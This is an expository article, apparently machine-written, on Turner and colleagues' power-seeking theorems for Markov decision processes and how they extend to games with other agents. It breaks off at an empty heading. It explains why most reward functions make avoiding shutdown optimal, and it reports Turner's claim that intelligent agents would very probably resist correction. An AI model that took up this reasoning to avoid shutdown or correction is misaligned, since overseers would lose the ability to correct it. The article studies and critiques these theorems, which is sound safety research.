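# Treating other agents as part of the environment in Markov decision processes, and what that does to the power-seeking theorems

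## What do the power-seeking theorems prove about a single agent?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a single agent that acts step by step in a world that responds to each action, sometimes partly by chance. Researchers use it mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from rewards. Because the model has only one decision-maker, anyone who applies it to a world with other people, firms or programs has to treat them as part of the environment, by including their behaviour in the description of how the world responds.

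Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell have argued that highly intelligent agents, including advanced AI systems, would tend to seek power because survival and resources help with almost any goal. Bostrom calls this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Critics, including Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, have replied that such fears attribute human drives to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this dispute in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proving that in certain MDPs most goals make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. (Later work usually cites the version from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021).) The theorems cover one agent in one environment, although the worry that prompted them is about an agent among people.

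### The model and its vocabulary

An MDP starts with a finite set S of states and a finite set A of actions. A transition rule T gives, for each state s and action a, the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Turner and colleagues call ⟨S, A, T⟩ a rewardless MDP because they want to hold it constant while varying the agent's goal.

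A reward function r represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. A reward t steps away has weight γ^t, so with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is stationary if the choice depends only on the current state. A policy's value is the expected discounted sum of its rewards, and an optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state. A single agent in an MDP always has an optimal policy that is stationary and doesn't randomise, so Turner and colleagues need to consider only policies of that kind.

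A Markov game is an MDP with several players. It is a tuple ⟨N, S, (A_i), T, (r_i), γ⟩, where N = {1, …, n} is the set of players, S is the set of states, A_i is the set of actions open to player i, r_i is player i's reward function and γ is the discount rate. The transition rule T takes a state and one action from every player and returns the probabilities of the next state, so a single player's action no longer determines those probabilities. When n = 1, the game is an ordinary MDP.

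### Measuring options

The proofs rest on a way of separating what an agent can do from what it wants. Suppose the agent starts in state s and follows policy π. Its visit distribution is a list with one entry per state, recording how much discounted time the policy spends there:

f(γ) = Σ γ^t · (probability of being in each state at time t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ). The policy's value is f · r, the sum of each entry times the reward of its state. The environment determines f and the goal determines r. If F(s) is the set of visit distributions the agent can produce from s by choosing a policy, then the optimal value V*(s, γ) is the largest f · r over all f in F(s).

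Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an environment of eight states. The agent begins at a fork. One action takes it to a dead end, where it stays forever. Going left takes it through a passage to a pair of states, labeled L1 and L2 here. It can stay at L1 indefinitely, but from L2 it must return immediately to L1. Going right takes it through another passage to R1 and R2, where it can stay in either state or move between them. The dead end, L1, R1 and R2 are the four self-loop states (called "1-cycles" in the papers), meaning states where the agent can remain with certainty.

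The menu at the dead end has one item. At L1 it has two: stay, or alternate between L1 and L2. At R1 it has three: stay, alternate between R1 and R2, or move to R2 and stay there. No goal makes alternating between R1 and R2 strictly better than staying in whichever has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such items dominated and discard them where they can. Alternating between L1 and L2 is not dominated, because an agent that wants to be at L2 has no better way of spending time there.

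Their measure of power averages over goals. POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − r(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from some chosen distribution. Subtracting r(s) removes the reward for the agent's present position, over which it has no control. The factor in front keeps the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Behind the formula is a philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals.

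Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. At the dead end the agent receives the same reward forever, so POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. From R1 the agent can settle in the better of two states. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so the POWER of R1 is 2/3, whatever the discount rate. The POWER of L1 is between these values, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), because an agent that prefers L2 can be there only every other step. With γ = 1/2, this is 11/18, or about 0.61.

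These figures depend on the distribution of goals. If the only goal in the distribution rewards the dead end and nothing else, the dead end has the highest POWER of any state. Turner and colleagues therefore used permutations to compare states without assuming a particular distribution.

### What "most goals" means

A reward function's orbit is the set of all functions obtained by shuffling which state gets which reward. If a function gives eight states eight different rewards, its orbit has 8! = 40,320 members. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a smaller example from a simplified Pac-Man with three final outcomes: a ghost kills the player, the player ends with a cherry, or the player ends with an apple. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, four of the six possible orders assign the 10 to a fruit, so survival is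 optimal for two thirds of the orbit.

"Most goals" is defined in terms of orbits. An option X beats an option Y for most goals, written X ≥most Y, when, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour X as strictly favour Y. The definition also covers orbits of distributions over reward functions, where the shuffling acts on every function in the distribution at once. A single known goal is the special case of a distribution with no spread.

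The phrase means less than it may seem to. Ties count for neither side, so a constant reward function satisfies the inequality as 0 ≥ 0. In general, it follows that at least half of each orbit weakly agrees. The comparisons also hold only pair by pair. The dead end has less POWER than L1 for most distributions, and L1 has less than R1 for most distributions, but the two inequalities may hold for different sets of distributions. The count also gives every member of an orbit equal weight, though Turner and colleagues note that some members may in practice be more likely than others to be the goal someone specifies.

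One set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if some swap of state labels turns the second set into a subset of the first. The swap, written φ, must exchange states in pairs or leave them unchanged, so that applying it twice restores the original labels. For example, if φ exchanges L1 with R1 and L2 with R2, the two items on the menu at L1 (stay, alternate) become two of the three items on the menu at R1, so the menu at R1 contains a copy of the menu at L1.

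### The theorems

Proposition 6.6 compares states. If F(s) contains a copy of the non-dominated part of F(s′), then

POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.

If s also has a non-dominated item outside the copy, the reverse relation fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. R1 and L1 meet both conditions, because moving to R2 and staying there has no counterpart on the left.

Proposition 6.9 compares actions. Let F_a be the visit distributions from s of all policies that take action a at s, and let F_a contain a copy of F_a′. Provided that the agent cannot return to s after a′, action a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′ for most distributions of goals. Provided that the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking those actions (or equivalent ones) at s, we also have

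P(a is optimal at s) ≥most P(a′ is optimal at s).

Again, if action a has an extra non-dominated item, the reverse does not hold. At the fork, this means that going right is optimal for most goals when the alternative is going left, and that it is also the POWER-seeking choice. Turner and colleagues suggest that, for the same reason, an agent walking through a room with a vase would tend not to break the vase immediately.

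Exact copies of whole menus are rare because the match has to hold at every step, including in states the agent passes through only once. The other three results avoid this requirement by letting γ go to 1, where only the average reward over an unlimited future matters. They replace the visit distribution with the long-run distribution, which is the share of time a policy spends in each state over that future. (The papers call it a recurrent state distribution, or RSD.) There are six of these from the fork: staying at the dead end, at L1, at R1 or at R2, alternating on the left, and alternating on the right.

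By Proposition 6.12, if the long-run distributions available from s contain a copy of the non-dominated ones available from s′, then POWER(s, 1) ≥most POWER(s′, 1). Theorem 6.13 concerns where agents end up. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run distributions available from s. Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, and that the non-dominated distributions outside both sets share no states with those inside. Then

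P(some member of D is average-optimal) ≥most P(some member of D′ is average-optimal).

If D has a non-dominated member left over, the reverse does not hold. This means that agents that maximise average reward tend to end up in the larger set.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single self-loop state x. If the agent can also reach and hold some other state, then for most goals staying at x is not the best long-run behaviour. If there is a third such state, the reverse claim, that staying at x is best for most goals, is false. The corollary bears on shutdown because many models represent shutting the agent down as sending it to a terminal state, which it can never leave. So for most goals the average-optimal policy avoids shutdown altogether. The corollary is weaker for an ordinary self-loop state, because the agent can visit that state and then leave. A robot that tends not to idle in the centre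 of a room, for example, may still pass through it.

The clauses about the reverse relation are also modest. A single orbit can make "≤most" fail, so its failure does not imply a strict majority in every orbit. Turner and colleagues find such an orbit using distributions that draw each state's reward independently from the same continuous source. Shuffling the state labels leaves such a distribution unchanged, so its orbit contains only that distribution, which strictly favours the larger side.

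### The swap behind the proofs

An example shows the idea behind all of this. Suppose r gives reward 1 to L1 and L2 and nothing elsewhere. With γ = 1/2, the optimal value is 2 at L1 and 0 at R1, so it is higher at the state with the smaller menu. Exchanging the labels as before produces a new goal that gives reward 1 to R1 and R2, and the optimal value becomes 0 at L1 and 2 at R1.

The same happens for any goal that favours the smaller menu. Call the smaller set A and the larger set B, and suppose that the swap φ turns A into a part of B, written φA. Let best(A, r) be the highest value that goal r can obtain from A. Relabelling the options and the goal together changes nothing, and a set never does worse than a part of itself. If r strictly favours A, then

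best(B, φr) ≥ best(φA, φr) = best(A, r) > best(B, r) ≥ best(φA, r) = best(A, φr).

Comparing the two ends shows that the swapped goal φr strictly favours B. The last equality holds because doing the swap twice restores the labels. The swap is reversible, so different goals have different partners, and each partner lies in the same orbit as the original. Each goal in the orbit that favours A therefore has its own partner that favours B, so at least as many goals in the orbit favour B as favour A. The same argument works for POWER, with averages over a distribution in place of single values.

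For optimality, the swap must also leave the agent's other options unchanged. An option is optimal only if it beats everything else the agent could do, including options in neither A nor B, and a swap that changed those options could improve one of them relative to those in A and B. Theorem 6.13 therefore requires that outside distributions share no states with those inside, so that the swap can change only the states that D and D′ use.

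The chain doesn't assume ambition or a drive to survive, but it does use the same sets A and B on both sides of the strict inequality, once for the goal r and once for the goal φr. If the available options changed with the goal, the middle step would no longer follow.

### Assumptions and admitted gaps

The theorems assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent fully observes the current state and acts optimally, and that reward depends only on the state. They also assume that the transition rule is the same for every goal in the orbit, which the swap requires, and that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one.

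The theorems don't assume determinism. Turner and colleagues made the fork deterministic to keep the illustration clear, but the transition rule in their definitions returns probabilities, and visit distributions are expectations. Their only worry about chance is that irregular randomness can make exact copies hard to find.

Optimal play is a strong assumption. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks hide part of the state. Its appendix gives an example of the problem: some policy has you pick the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. The paper therefore also defines a version of POWER relative to the policies an agent knows how to find. By that measure, a state with fewer outcomes can give a limited agent more power than a state with more, if reaching the extra outcomes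 requires finding one action among an astronomical number.

An action that leads to more POWER is also not always more likely to be optimal. In another small environment from the appendix, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4, while going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3. With uniform random rewards and in the limit as γ approaches 1, going north is optimal with probability only 1/3. This can happen because POWER is an average over goals, so large gains for a minority of goals can raise it. To draw both conclusions about the same action, Turner and colleagues consider forks where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run distributions and one set contains a copy of the other. They think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

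Extrapolating from the theorems, Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. But they write that they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower those agents. The theorems alone seem unable to settle this, because POWER measures what one agent can achieve, and no quantity in the proofs measures what other agents lose.

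*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's 2022 doctoral dissertation, argues that since most agent goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent would "very probably" resist correction. This goes further than the theorems, which establish a result for most members of every orbit. Getting from there to a high probability requires assuming that the goals of real systems are spread more or less evenly across permutations. However, the 2019 paper itself notes that designers usually try to specify good reward functions. It adds that it may still be hard to find the members of the orbit that do not reward bad behaviour. That may well be true, but it is a claim about engineering that the theorems neither include nor imply.

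### Beyond optimal agents

Turner and his doctoral adviser, Prasad Tadepalli, revisited the assumption of optimal play and observed that the swap argument hardly uses it. The argument needs only a decision procedure whose choice changes when its settings change in the right way. Let θ stand for the settings (a reward function, for instance) and let p(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure picks an outcome from set A. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ such that, whenever p(A | θ) exceeds p(B | θ), the permuted settings φθ reverse the inequality. For such a procedure, B is at least as likely as A for most settings, by the same pairing as before.

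Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for agents that maximise expected utility, agents that minimise it, and agents that choose at random with a bias towards higher utility. They also prove it for satisficers, which pick at random among all options above a threshold. In the Pac-Man example, a satisficer with threshold 3 favours survival in two of the six orders and is evenly split in the other four. This still satisfies the definition of "most", since the satisficer never favours death. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that always picks death whatever its settings, because that procedure is not retargetable.

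Turner and Tadepalli are less certain about trained systems. Their case study is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects items. Suppose the reward depends on the items the player holds at the end. A player who never leaves the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. The other rooms contain swords, torches and amulets, and swapping the key's value with that of any of these items gives the player a reason to leave. A perfect maximiser therefore tends to leave the room. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, does not, because it never learns to reach even the first key and so behaves the same under every such reward. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better learning algorithms will be more retargetable. They call this speculation for real-world agents, and they note that reward may not describe what a trained network ends up pursuing.

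The 2022 paper also proves a stronger bound. The original theorems guarantee only that the larger option is favoured at least as often as the smaller one. In Pac-Man, swapping death with either of the two fruits turns an order that favours death into one that favours survival, and the two swaps give different orders. In general, suppose that B contains n copies of A, with n swaps that do not interfere with one another. Then each setting that favours A is matched with n settings of its own that favour B, so B is at least as good as A in at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit. With two fruits, this gives the two thirds found above by listing the orders.

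At the fork, the dead end can be compared with the three other self-loop states (L1, R1 and R2). This gives n = 3, so avoiding the dead end is average-optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit, up from one half in the 2019 theorems. The bound rises quickly as the number of states outside shutdown grows, and Turner and Tadepalli remark that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it average-optimal for Pac-Man to die at once. They did not count Pac-Man's end states to get that figure. To get it from the formula, there would have to be 999,999 copies of the immediate death, and the available options would have to stay the same while the goals change.

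## How does fixing the other players' policies leave a one-agent problem?

When another player can move the agent around, the agent's policy alone doesn't determine how much time it spends in each state. The menu F(s), which the proofs of Turner and colleagues rely on, is therefore undefined in a Markov game until we specify how the other players act. The simplest way to do this is to give each of them a fixed stationary policy. This leaves an ordinary MDP, called the induced MDP, for the one player who can still choose a policy.

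### Averaging over the other players

Suppose there is one other player. In state s the agent chooses action a, and the other player chooses action b with probability π(b | s). The game's transition rule gives the probability T(s′ | s, a, b) of moving to s′ after that pair of actions. The agent doesn't know which b will come up, so the probability it faces is the average

T_π(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b), summed over the other player's actions b.

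With several other players, b is a list of actions, one from each player. The players choose independently, so the weight of b is the product of the probabilities of those actions.

For example, suppose that pushing a door opens it with probability 0.8 if nobody is holding it shut and 0.2 if the other player is. If the other player holds it shut a quarter of the time, a push opens it with probability 0.75 · 0.8 + 0.25 · 0.2 = 0.65. The agent faces the same decision as it would if nobody else were there and the door opened only 65% of the time because of a bad hinge.

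The weights add up to 1, so the average is a probability distribution over next states. It is Markov because T depends only on the current state and actions, and π depends only on the current state. If the other player's choice also depended on what the agent did three steps ago, the average would vary with the history, and no rule of the form T_π(s′ | s, a) would describe it.

The averaging also shrinks the problem. If ten players have five actions each, the game's transition rule must cover almost ten million joint actions in every state, while the induced rule covers five actions. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) uses this reduction in games where a single shared function tracks every player's gain from changing policy. Its algorithm finds stable combinations of policies by repeatedly solving one-agent MDPs.

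### Why the optimal policy is a best response

A best response is a policy that does at least as well as any other the agent could use against the other players' actual policies. Once those policies are fixed, every sequence of states and agent actions has the same probability in the game as in the induced MDP. If the rewards also match, each of the agent's policies has the same value in both, so a policy is optimal in the induced MDP exactly when it is a best response in the game.

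Like any MDP, the induced one has an optimal policy that is stationary and doesn't randomise, so the agent always has a best response of that kind. To see why, let V*(s) be the optimal value of state s in the induced MDP. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

V*(s) = r(s) + γ · max over a of Σ T_π(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′), summed over next states s′.

If we put any guess for V* into the right-hand side, the error of the result is at most γ times the error of the guess, so for γ below 1 the equation has exactly one solution. An agent gains nothing by randomising between actions, because it then gets an average of the numbers inside the maximum, which can't exceed the largest of them. Remembering the past doesn't help either, since the current state already contains everything about the past that affects what happens next.

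Unpredictability is good advice in games such as rock-paper-scissors because randomising protects a player against an opponent who adapts. If the opponent's policy is fixed and known to be rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, playing paper every time is a best response.

### From Shapley to a 2026 monograph

Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced the model for two players with exactly opposed interests. In his games, every step has some chance of being the last (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*). This can have the same effect as discounting, because if play continues with probability γ at each step, a reward t steps away arrives with probability γ^t. Shapley also proved that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, so assuming a stationary opponent is not artificial, at least in his setting.

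Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp later used the reduction as one step of a method for solving such games. In *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* they extended Shapley's model to play that never ends, and noted that the game reduces to a simpler problem when one player is a dummy. Raghavan, in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, describes their method for the discounted case. It starts with a guess at the value of each state and finds a strategy for the second player that would be optimal if the guess were right. It then holds that strategy fixed while it solves the first player's resulting MDP, and uses the values from the solution as the next guess. The second player's strategy can change from one round to the next, and the guesses converge to the value of the game.

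*Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) introduced the model to AI researchers, who had mostly been working with MDPs. Littman called the MDP view solipsistic because in it "secondary agents can only be part of the environment" and so cannot adapt. He showed what this leaves out with a simple two-player game whose optimal policy is random.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states the reduction exactly in Proposition 7.11. If every player but one follows a fixed stationary policy, the remaining player faces an MDP with the averaged transition rule, and the optimal policies in that MDP are the player's best responses. The monograph is a preprint, but the argument above already proves the result.

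More usefully, he separates three claims that people make when they call a game an MDP. The first, a definitional identity, is that the two are the same mathematical object under different names, as when a Markov game has only one player. The second, an exact reduction, is that the objects differ, but a theorem translates one into the other and preserves the value of every policy, and therefore the solutions. The third and weaker claim, a structural analogy, is that the two look alike, but the translation either fails to preserve the solutions or needs an assumption that the game may violate.

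By this standard, fixing the other players' policies is an exact reduction. Treating the other agents as part of the environment is often only an analogy, because people apply the idea to training runs in which all the agents are learning at once. In those runs, the policies that Proposition 7.11 holds constant change between episodes, and the transition rule changes with them.

The analogy can still be useful. Cui and colleagues point out that algorithms in which each agent ignores changes in the others' policies have performed surprisingly well in practice. Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2022), in *Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller*, study players who wrongly assume that everyone else follows a stationary policy, and who respond optimally to their current estimate of it. In certain games, these players' beliefs provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies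 that are all best responses to one another. The assumption is true at the equilibrium, but a theorem about a fixed environment does not cover the period before that, when the assumption is false.

### What happens to the rewards

Turner and colleagues' theorems assume that rewards depend on states, so averaging over the other players' actions leaves the rewards unchanged. If being in a certain room is worth 0.7 to the agent, it is worth 0.7 whatever the other player does there, though the other player can affect how often the agent is in the room. The one-agent problem doesn't include the other players' reward functions, because what those players want affects the agent only through the policies they follow.

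Game theorists usually let rewards depend on everybody's actions, and Proposition 7.11 covers this case too. The agent's reward for taking action a in state s then also becomes an average over the other players' actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Garrido-Merchán's version, a player receives 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Against a partner who cooperates a quarter of the time, cooperating earns 0.25 · 3 = 0.75 on average and defecting earns 0.25 · 5 + 0.75 · 1 = 2. Against a partner who always cooperates, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 5.

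The result is still an MDP with optimal policies, but the power-seeking theorems don't cover it because they assume rewards on states. The prisoner's dilemma has only one state, so a reward on states would be a single number that couldn't distinguish cooperating from defecting, and every orbit would have only one member. The averaged rewards also depend on the partner's policy, so changing that policy would change the agent's goal along with its options. The swap argument depends on varying the goal while the options stay fixed. Including the latest joint action in the state would allow rewards on states again, but it multiplies the states and so changes the orbits.

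### When one player controls the dynamics

In some games only one player's actions affect the next state. Sayin and colleagues call these single-controller games and mention applications in communications, control and economics. If the agent is the controller, T(s′ | s, a, b) is the same for every b, so averaging over b gives the same induced transition rule whatever policies the others follow. This holds even if they learn, remember the past or know the agent's goal. If rewards depend only on the state, the theorems apply exactly as they would if the agent were alone.

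This no longer holds when rewards depend on joint actions. As Sayin and colleagues note, a player's total payoff then still depends on everyone's strategy, so each player's environment changes whenever the others change their strategies.

If another player controls the transitions and rewards depend only on states, the agent has nothing to decide, because all its policies produce the same visit distribution. Raghavan gives a two-state example in which one player chooses the row of a payoff table, the other chooses the column, and the column alone determines the next state. The row player still has a unique optimal strategy, which is to choose the first row in state 1 with probability 0.9875 when the discount rate is 0.9. The row player would have nothing to decide if the payoffs depended only on the state rather than on both players' choices.

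The first of these cases is less reassuring about power-seeking than it looks. The theorems carry over without any assumption about other people's behaviour exactly when other people cannot affect what happens to the agent. A person who can switch the agent off can affect what happens to it, so a world with such a person in it is not a single-controller game with the agent in control.

### A game with four states

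A small constructed example shows the reduction in a game where the other player does affect the dynamics. The four states are start, off, room 1 and room 2. At start, the agent chooses one of the other three states and moves there with certainty. If it moves to off, it stays there permanently. In a room, only the other player acts, choosing either "keep", which leaves the agent there for another step, or "switch", which moves the agent to the other room. The agent's reward depends only on the state.

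No averaging is needed at start or in off, where the other player has no part. In the rooms, the induced transition rule depends on the policy we fix:

| Other player's policy | Next state from room 1 | Next state from room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep | Room 1 | Room 2 |
| Always switch | Room 2 | Room 1 |
| Toss a fair coin each step | Room 1 or room 2, probability 1/2 each | Room 1 or room 2, probability 1/2 each |

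Each row describes a different MDP with the same states and actions. Under the second and third policies, the agent cannot settle in a single room, which changes the options it has at the start.

The "keep" case is the easiest to solve. The agent's one choice decides where it spends the rest of time, so there are three visit distributions from start. Each has the entry 1 for start and γ/(1 − γ) for the chosen destination. The optimal value is therefore

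V*(start) = r(start) + γ/(1 − γ) · max(r(off), r(room 1), r(room 2)).

Suppose again that each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Off has the highest of the three rewards with probability 1/3, so staying on is optimal for 2/3 of goals. The formula for POWER simplifies to the average of the largest of three draws. All three fall below x with probability x³, so the largest averages 3/4, which is the POWER of start. These figures hold for every discount rate γ strictly between 0 and 1, and in the undiscounted limit as γ approaches 1.

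Turner and colleagues prove that no state's POWER can exceed the expected highest reward among all states, which is 4/5 for four uniform draws. Start's POWER is lower because the agent cannot stay there.

Counting over an orbit gives the same 2/3. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Off has a higher reward than both rooms in 8 of them, and at least one room has a higher reward than off in the other 16. Theorem 6.13 also applies, because exchanging off with room 1 turns {off} into {room 1}, a proper subset of {room 1, room 2}.

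Here too, POWER doesn't determine which actions are optimal for most goals. Once the agent is in a room, it can only stay there, so each room has POWER 1/2, the same as off. All three actions at start therefore lead to equal POWER, but staying on is optimal for most goals because there are two rooms and only one off state.

### Which policies to fix

The reduction works for any stationary policies, so it gives no reason to choose one row of the table over another. Another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, a game between two players with opposed interests, shows how much can depend on this choice. The game alternates between two states whatever the players do, with γ = 0.9. Under the policies he fixes for them, the first player earns 6.71 from the opening state. The value of the game there, which the first player can guarantee against any opponent, is 4.74, so the second player is playing badly.

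The first player could do better still against the same opponent. The best available actions earn 0.5 on average in the opening state and 2.25 in the other, so the best response is worth (0.5 + 0.9 · 2.25)/(1 − 0.81), or 13.29. All three figures are for the same player starting in the same state under the same rules.

Perhaps the most natural choice is to fix the other players' policies at what they have been observed to do. This works as long as they keep doing it. But *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) points out that when one player changes strategy, the others revise theirs, so each player is responding to strategies that keep changing.

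A Nash equilibrium avoids this, because no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Raghavan credits Fink and Takahashi with independently proving that every discounted game of this kind has an equilibrium in stationary policies, but a game may have several. In a one-state game that Garrido-Merchán uses, two players share a payoff of 10 if both choose their first action, 6 if both choose their second and 4 if both choose their third. They lose 20 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and get nothing if only one chooses the third. Each of the three ways of matching is an equilibrium. If one player always chooses the first action, the other does best by choosing it too, but if one player chooses uniformly at random, the other does best by choosing the third, for an average payoff of 4/3.

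One could instead suppose that the other player wants the agent to fail. In the four-state game, such an opponent would keep the agent in the room with the lower reward and switch it out of the room with the higher reward. Swapping the two rooms' rewards would then reverse the opponent's policy, and therefore the transition rule that the reduction was supposed to hold fixed.

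## How are players who remember, learn or predict written into a larger state?

A stationary policy depends only on the current state, but we can include information about the past in that state. If another player's next move depends on something that happened earlier, such as how others treated them, we can add that information to the state, and the player's policy is then stationary. This enlarged state consists of the original state and whatever the other players remember or have learned.

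### A player who remembers one move

Tit-for-tat is a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. The payoffs in each round are the same as in the one-round version.

An agent that has cooperated for a hundred rounds cannot tell a tit-for-tat player from one who always cooperates. If we fixed the player's policy as "always cooperate", defecting would earn 5 in every round of the resulting MDP. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that keeps defecting earns 5 once and then 1 per round.

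Garrido-Merchán avoids this mistake by making the agent's own last move the state. This is also the other player's next move, so it settles what each action will earn:

| State | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| C: the other player will cooperate | Earns 3, next state C | Earns 5, next state D |
| D: the other player will defect | Earns 0, next state C | Earns 1, next state D |

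This is a complete MDP with two states, and play starts in C. If the agent defects once and then returns to cooperation, it gets 5 and 0 in two successive rounds instead of 3 and 3, and its later rewards are unchanged. Defecting once is therefore no better than cooperating throughout if 3 + 3γ ≥ 5, or γ ≥ 2/3, where γ is the discount rate. In state D, returning to cooperation at once is better than defecting a second time if γ > 1/3. A policy in an MDP is optimal if no single departure from it in any state increases the total discounted reward, so steady cooperation is optimal exactly when γ ≥ 2/3.

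With γ = 0.6, steady cooperation is worth 7.5, permanent defection 6.5 and a single defection 7.7. The best policy is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which is worth about 7.81. Garrido-Merchán treats alternation as the only deviation that sets the threshold of γ = 2/3, but a single defection equals steady cooperation in value at the same threshold, because alternating repeats the same two rounds of defecting and then cooperating.

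### Longer memories

The same construction works for any player with a finite memory that the agent can keep track of. Let m be the content of the other player's memory, and let π(b | s, m) be the probability that this player chooses action b. After each step, a rule u updates the memory to u(m, s, a, b). The probability of reaching state s′ with memory m′ is then

T_π(s′, m′ | s, m, a) = Σ π(b | s, m) · T(s′ | s, a, b), summed over the actions b for which u(m, s, a, b) = m′.

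This is the same average that we used for stationary policies, except that it also tracks the memory, and Proposition 7.11 still applies. Adding the memory makes the state space larger. If nine other players can each remember one of two things, there are 2⁹ = 512 times as many states as before.

Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, prove that an agent gains nothing by remembering more than the other players do. They define a K-memory strategy as one that depends on the current state and on the states and joint actions of the last K steps. If all the other players use K-memory strategies, the agent has a best response that is also a K-memory strategy and doesn't randomise. If the others' memories differ in length, the agent needs only as much memory as the one who remembers most.

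The proof compares any policy that uses more than the last K steps with a shortened version that uses only those steps. The shortened policy chooses each action with the probability the original would give it, averaged over all the earlier histories that could have led to those K steps. What happened more than K steps ago affects neither the game's transition rule nor the other players' choices, so each combination of recent history, state and action occurs equally often under both policies. They therefore earn the same reward.

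Each round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible joint actions, so ten rounds of memory give 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible recent histories. Often a much smaller record is enough. A "grim trigger" player cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects forever. Its move can depend on a defection any number of rounds ago, so this isn't a K-memory strategy for any K, but Zhu and Lin point out that it can be represented with a single yes-or-no marker of whether the agent has ever defected. Against this player, the agent can cooperate and get 3 every round, or defect and get 5 once, then 1 in every later round. Steady cooperation is optimal when γ is at least 1/2.

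Memory also makes it harder to decide which policies to fix. Zhu and Lin prove that, for every K, there is a Nash equilibrium in which all players use K-memory strategies, and that any payoffs achieved in such an equilibrium can also arise in one with longer memories. With stationary policies, the only equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is permanent defection. With one round of memory, two tit-for-tat players can sustain cooperation if they are patient enough. Garrido-Merchán also cites the folk theorem for repeated games, which implies that sufficiently patient players in the prisoner's dilemma can sustain almost any feasible pair of average payoffs above 1. Assuming that the other players are in equilibrium therefore does very little to narrow down the agent's MDP.

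### Players who learn

Zhu and Lin note that a player who learns still follows a single strategy, because a learning rule specifies what the player will do after every possible history. If we make the whole history the state, the agent always faces an MDP, whatever the others remember or infer from it. Garrido-Merchán uses this construction to show that a correspondence can be "exact and useless". After 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma there are about a trillion possible histories, and the agent never visits the same state twice.

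It is often better to record what the player has learned than everything it has seen. Most learning programs store what they have learned in a list of numbers, called parameters, and update them by a known rule. The parameters then serve as m in the formula above.

Suppose the other player keeps an estimate q of how likely the agent is to cooperate, and cooperates with probability q. After each round, q moves a tenth of the way towards 1 if the agent cooperated and a tenth of the way towards 0 if it defected. Starting from 0.5, one round takes it to 0.55 or 0.45. The agent's state is q. Defecting earns 1 + 4q on average and cooperating earns 3q, so defecting earns 1 + q more in that round. But it leaves q 0.1 lower than cooperating would.

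If the agent cooperates from then on, each unit of q is worth 3/(1 − 0.9γ) in future payoffs, because a difference in q shrinks by a tenth each round. Steady cooperation takes q towards 1, where the immediate gain from defecting approaches 2. Cooperation therefore remains optimal only if

0.1 · γ · 3/(1 − 0.9γ) ≥ 2,

which means γ ≥ 20/21, or about 0.95. If the estimate moved all the way to 0 or 1 after each round, the same calculation would give 2/3, since the player would simply be playing tit-for-tat. A slow learner is easier to exploit because it takes longer to react.

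The number of possible values of q doubles every round, so this MDP has infinitely many states even with only one parameter. Turner and colleagues assume finitely many states, so their theorems don't directly apply. A real computer can store only finitely many values, but that doesn't help much in practice, because a program with a thousand 32-bit parameters has up to 2³²⁰⁰⁰ settings, a number with more than 9,600 digits.

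When several programs learn together, the rules of each program's environment seem to keep changing, partly because the state it works with leaves out the other programs' parameters. If the state includes those parameters and anything else the learning rules use, the transition rule stays the same throughout training. The agent can then plan for how its actions will change what the others learn, as it does when it weighs what it would lose by lowering q.

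### Memory that the agent cannot see

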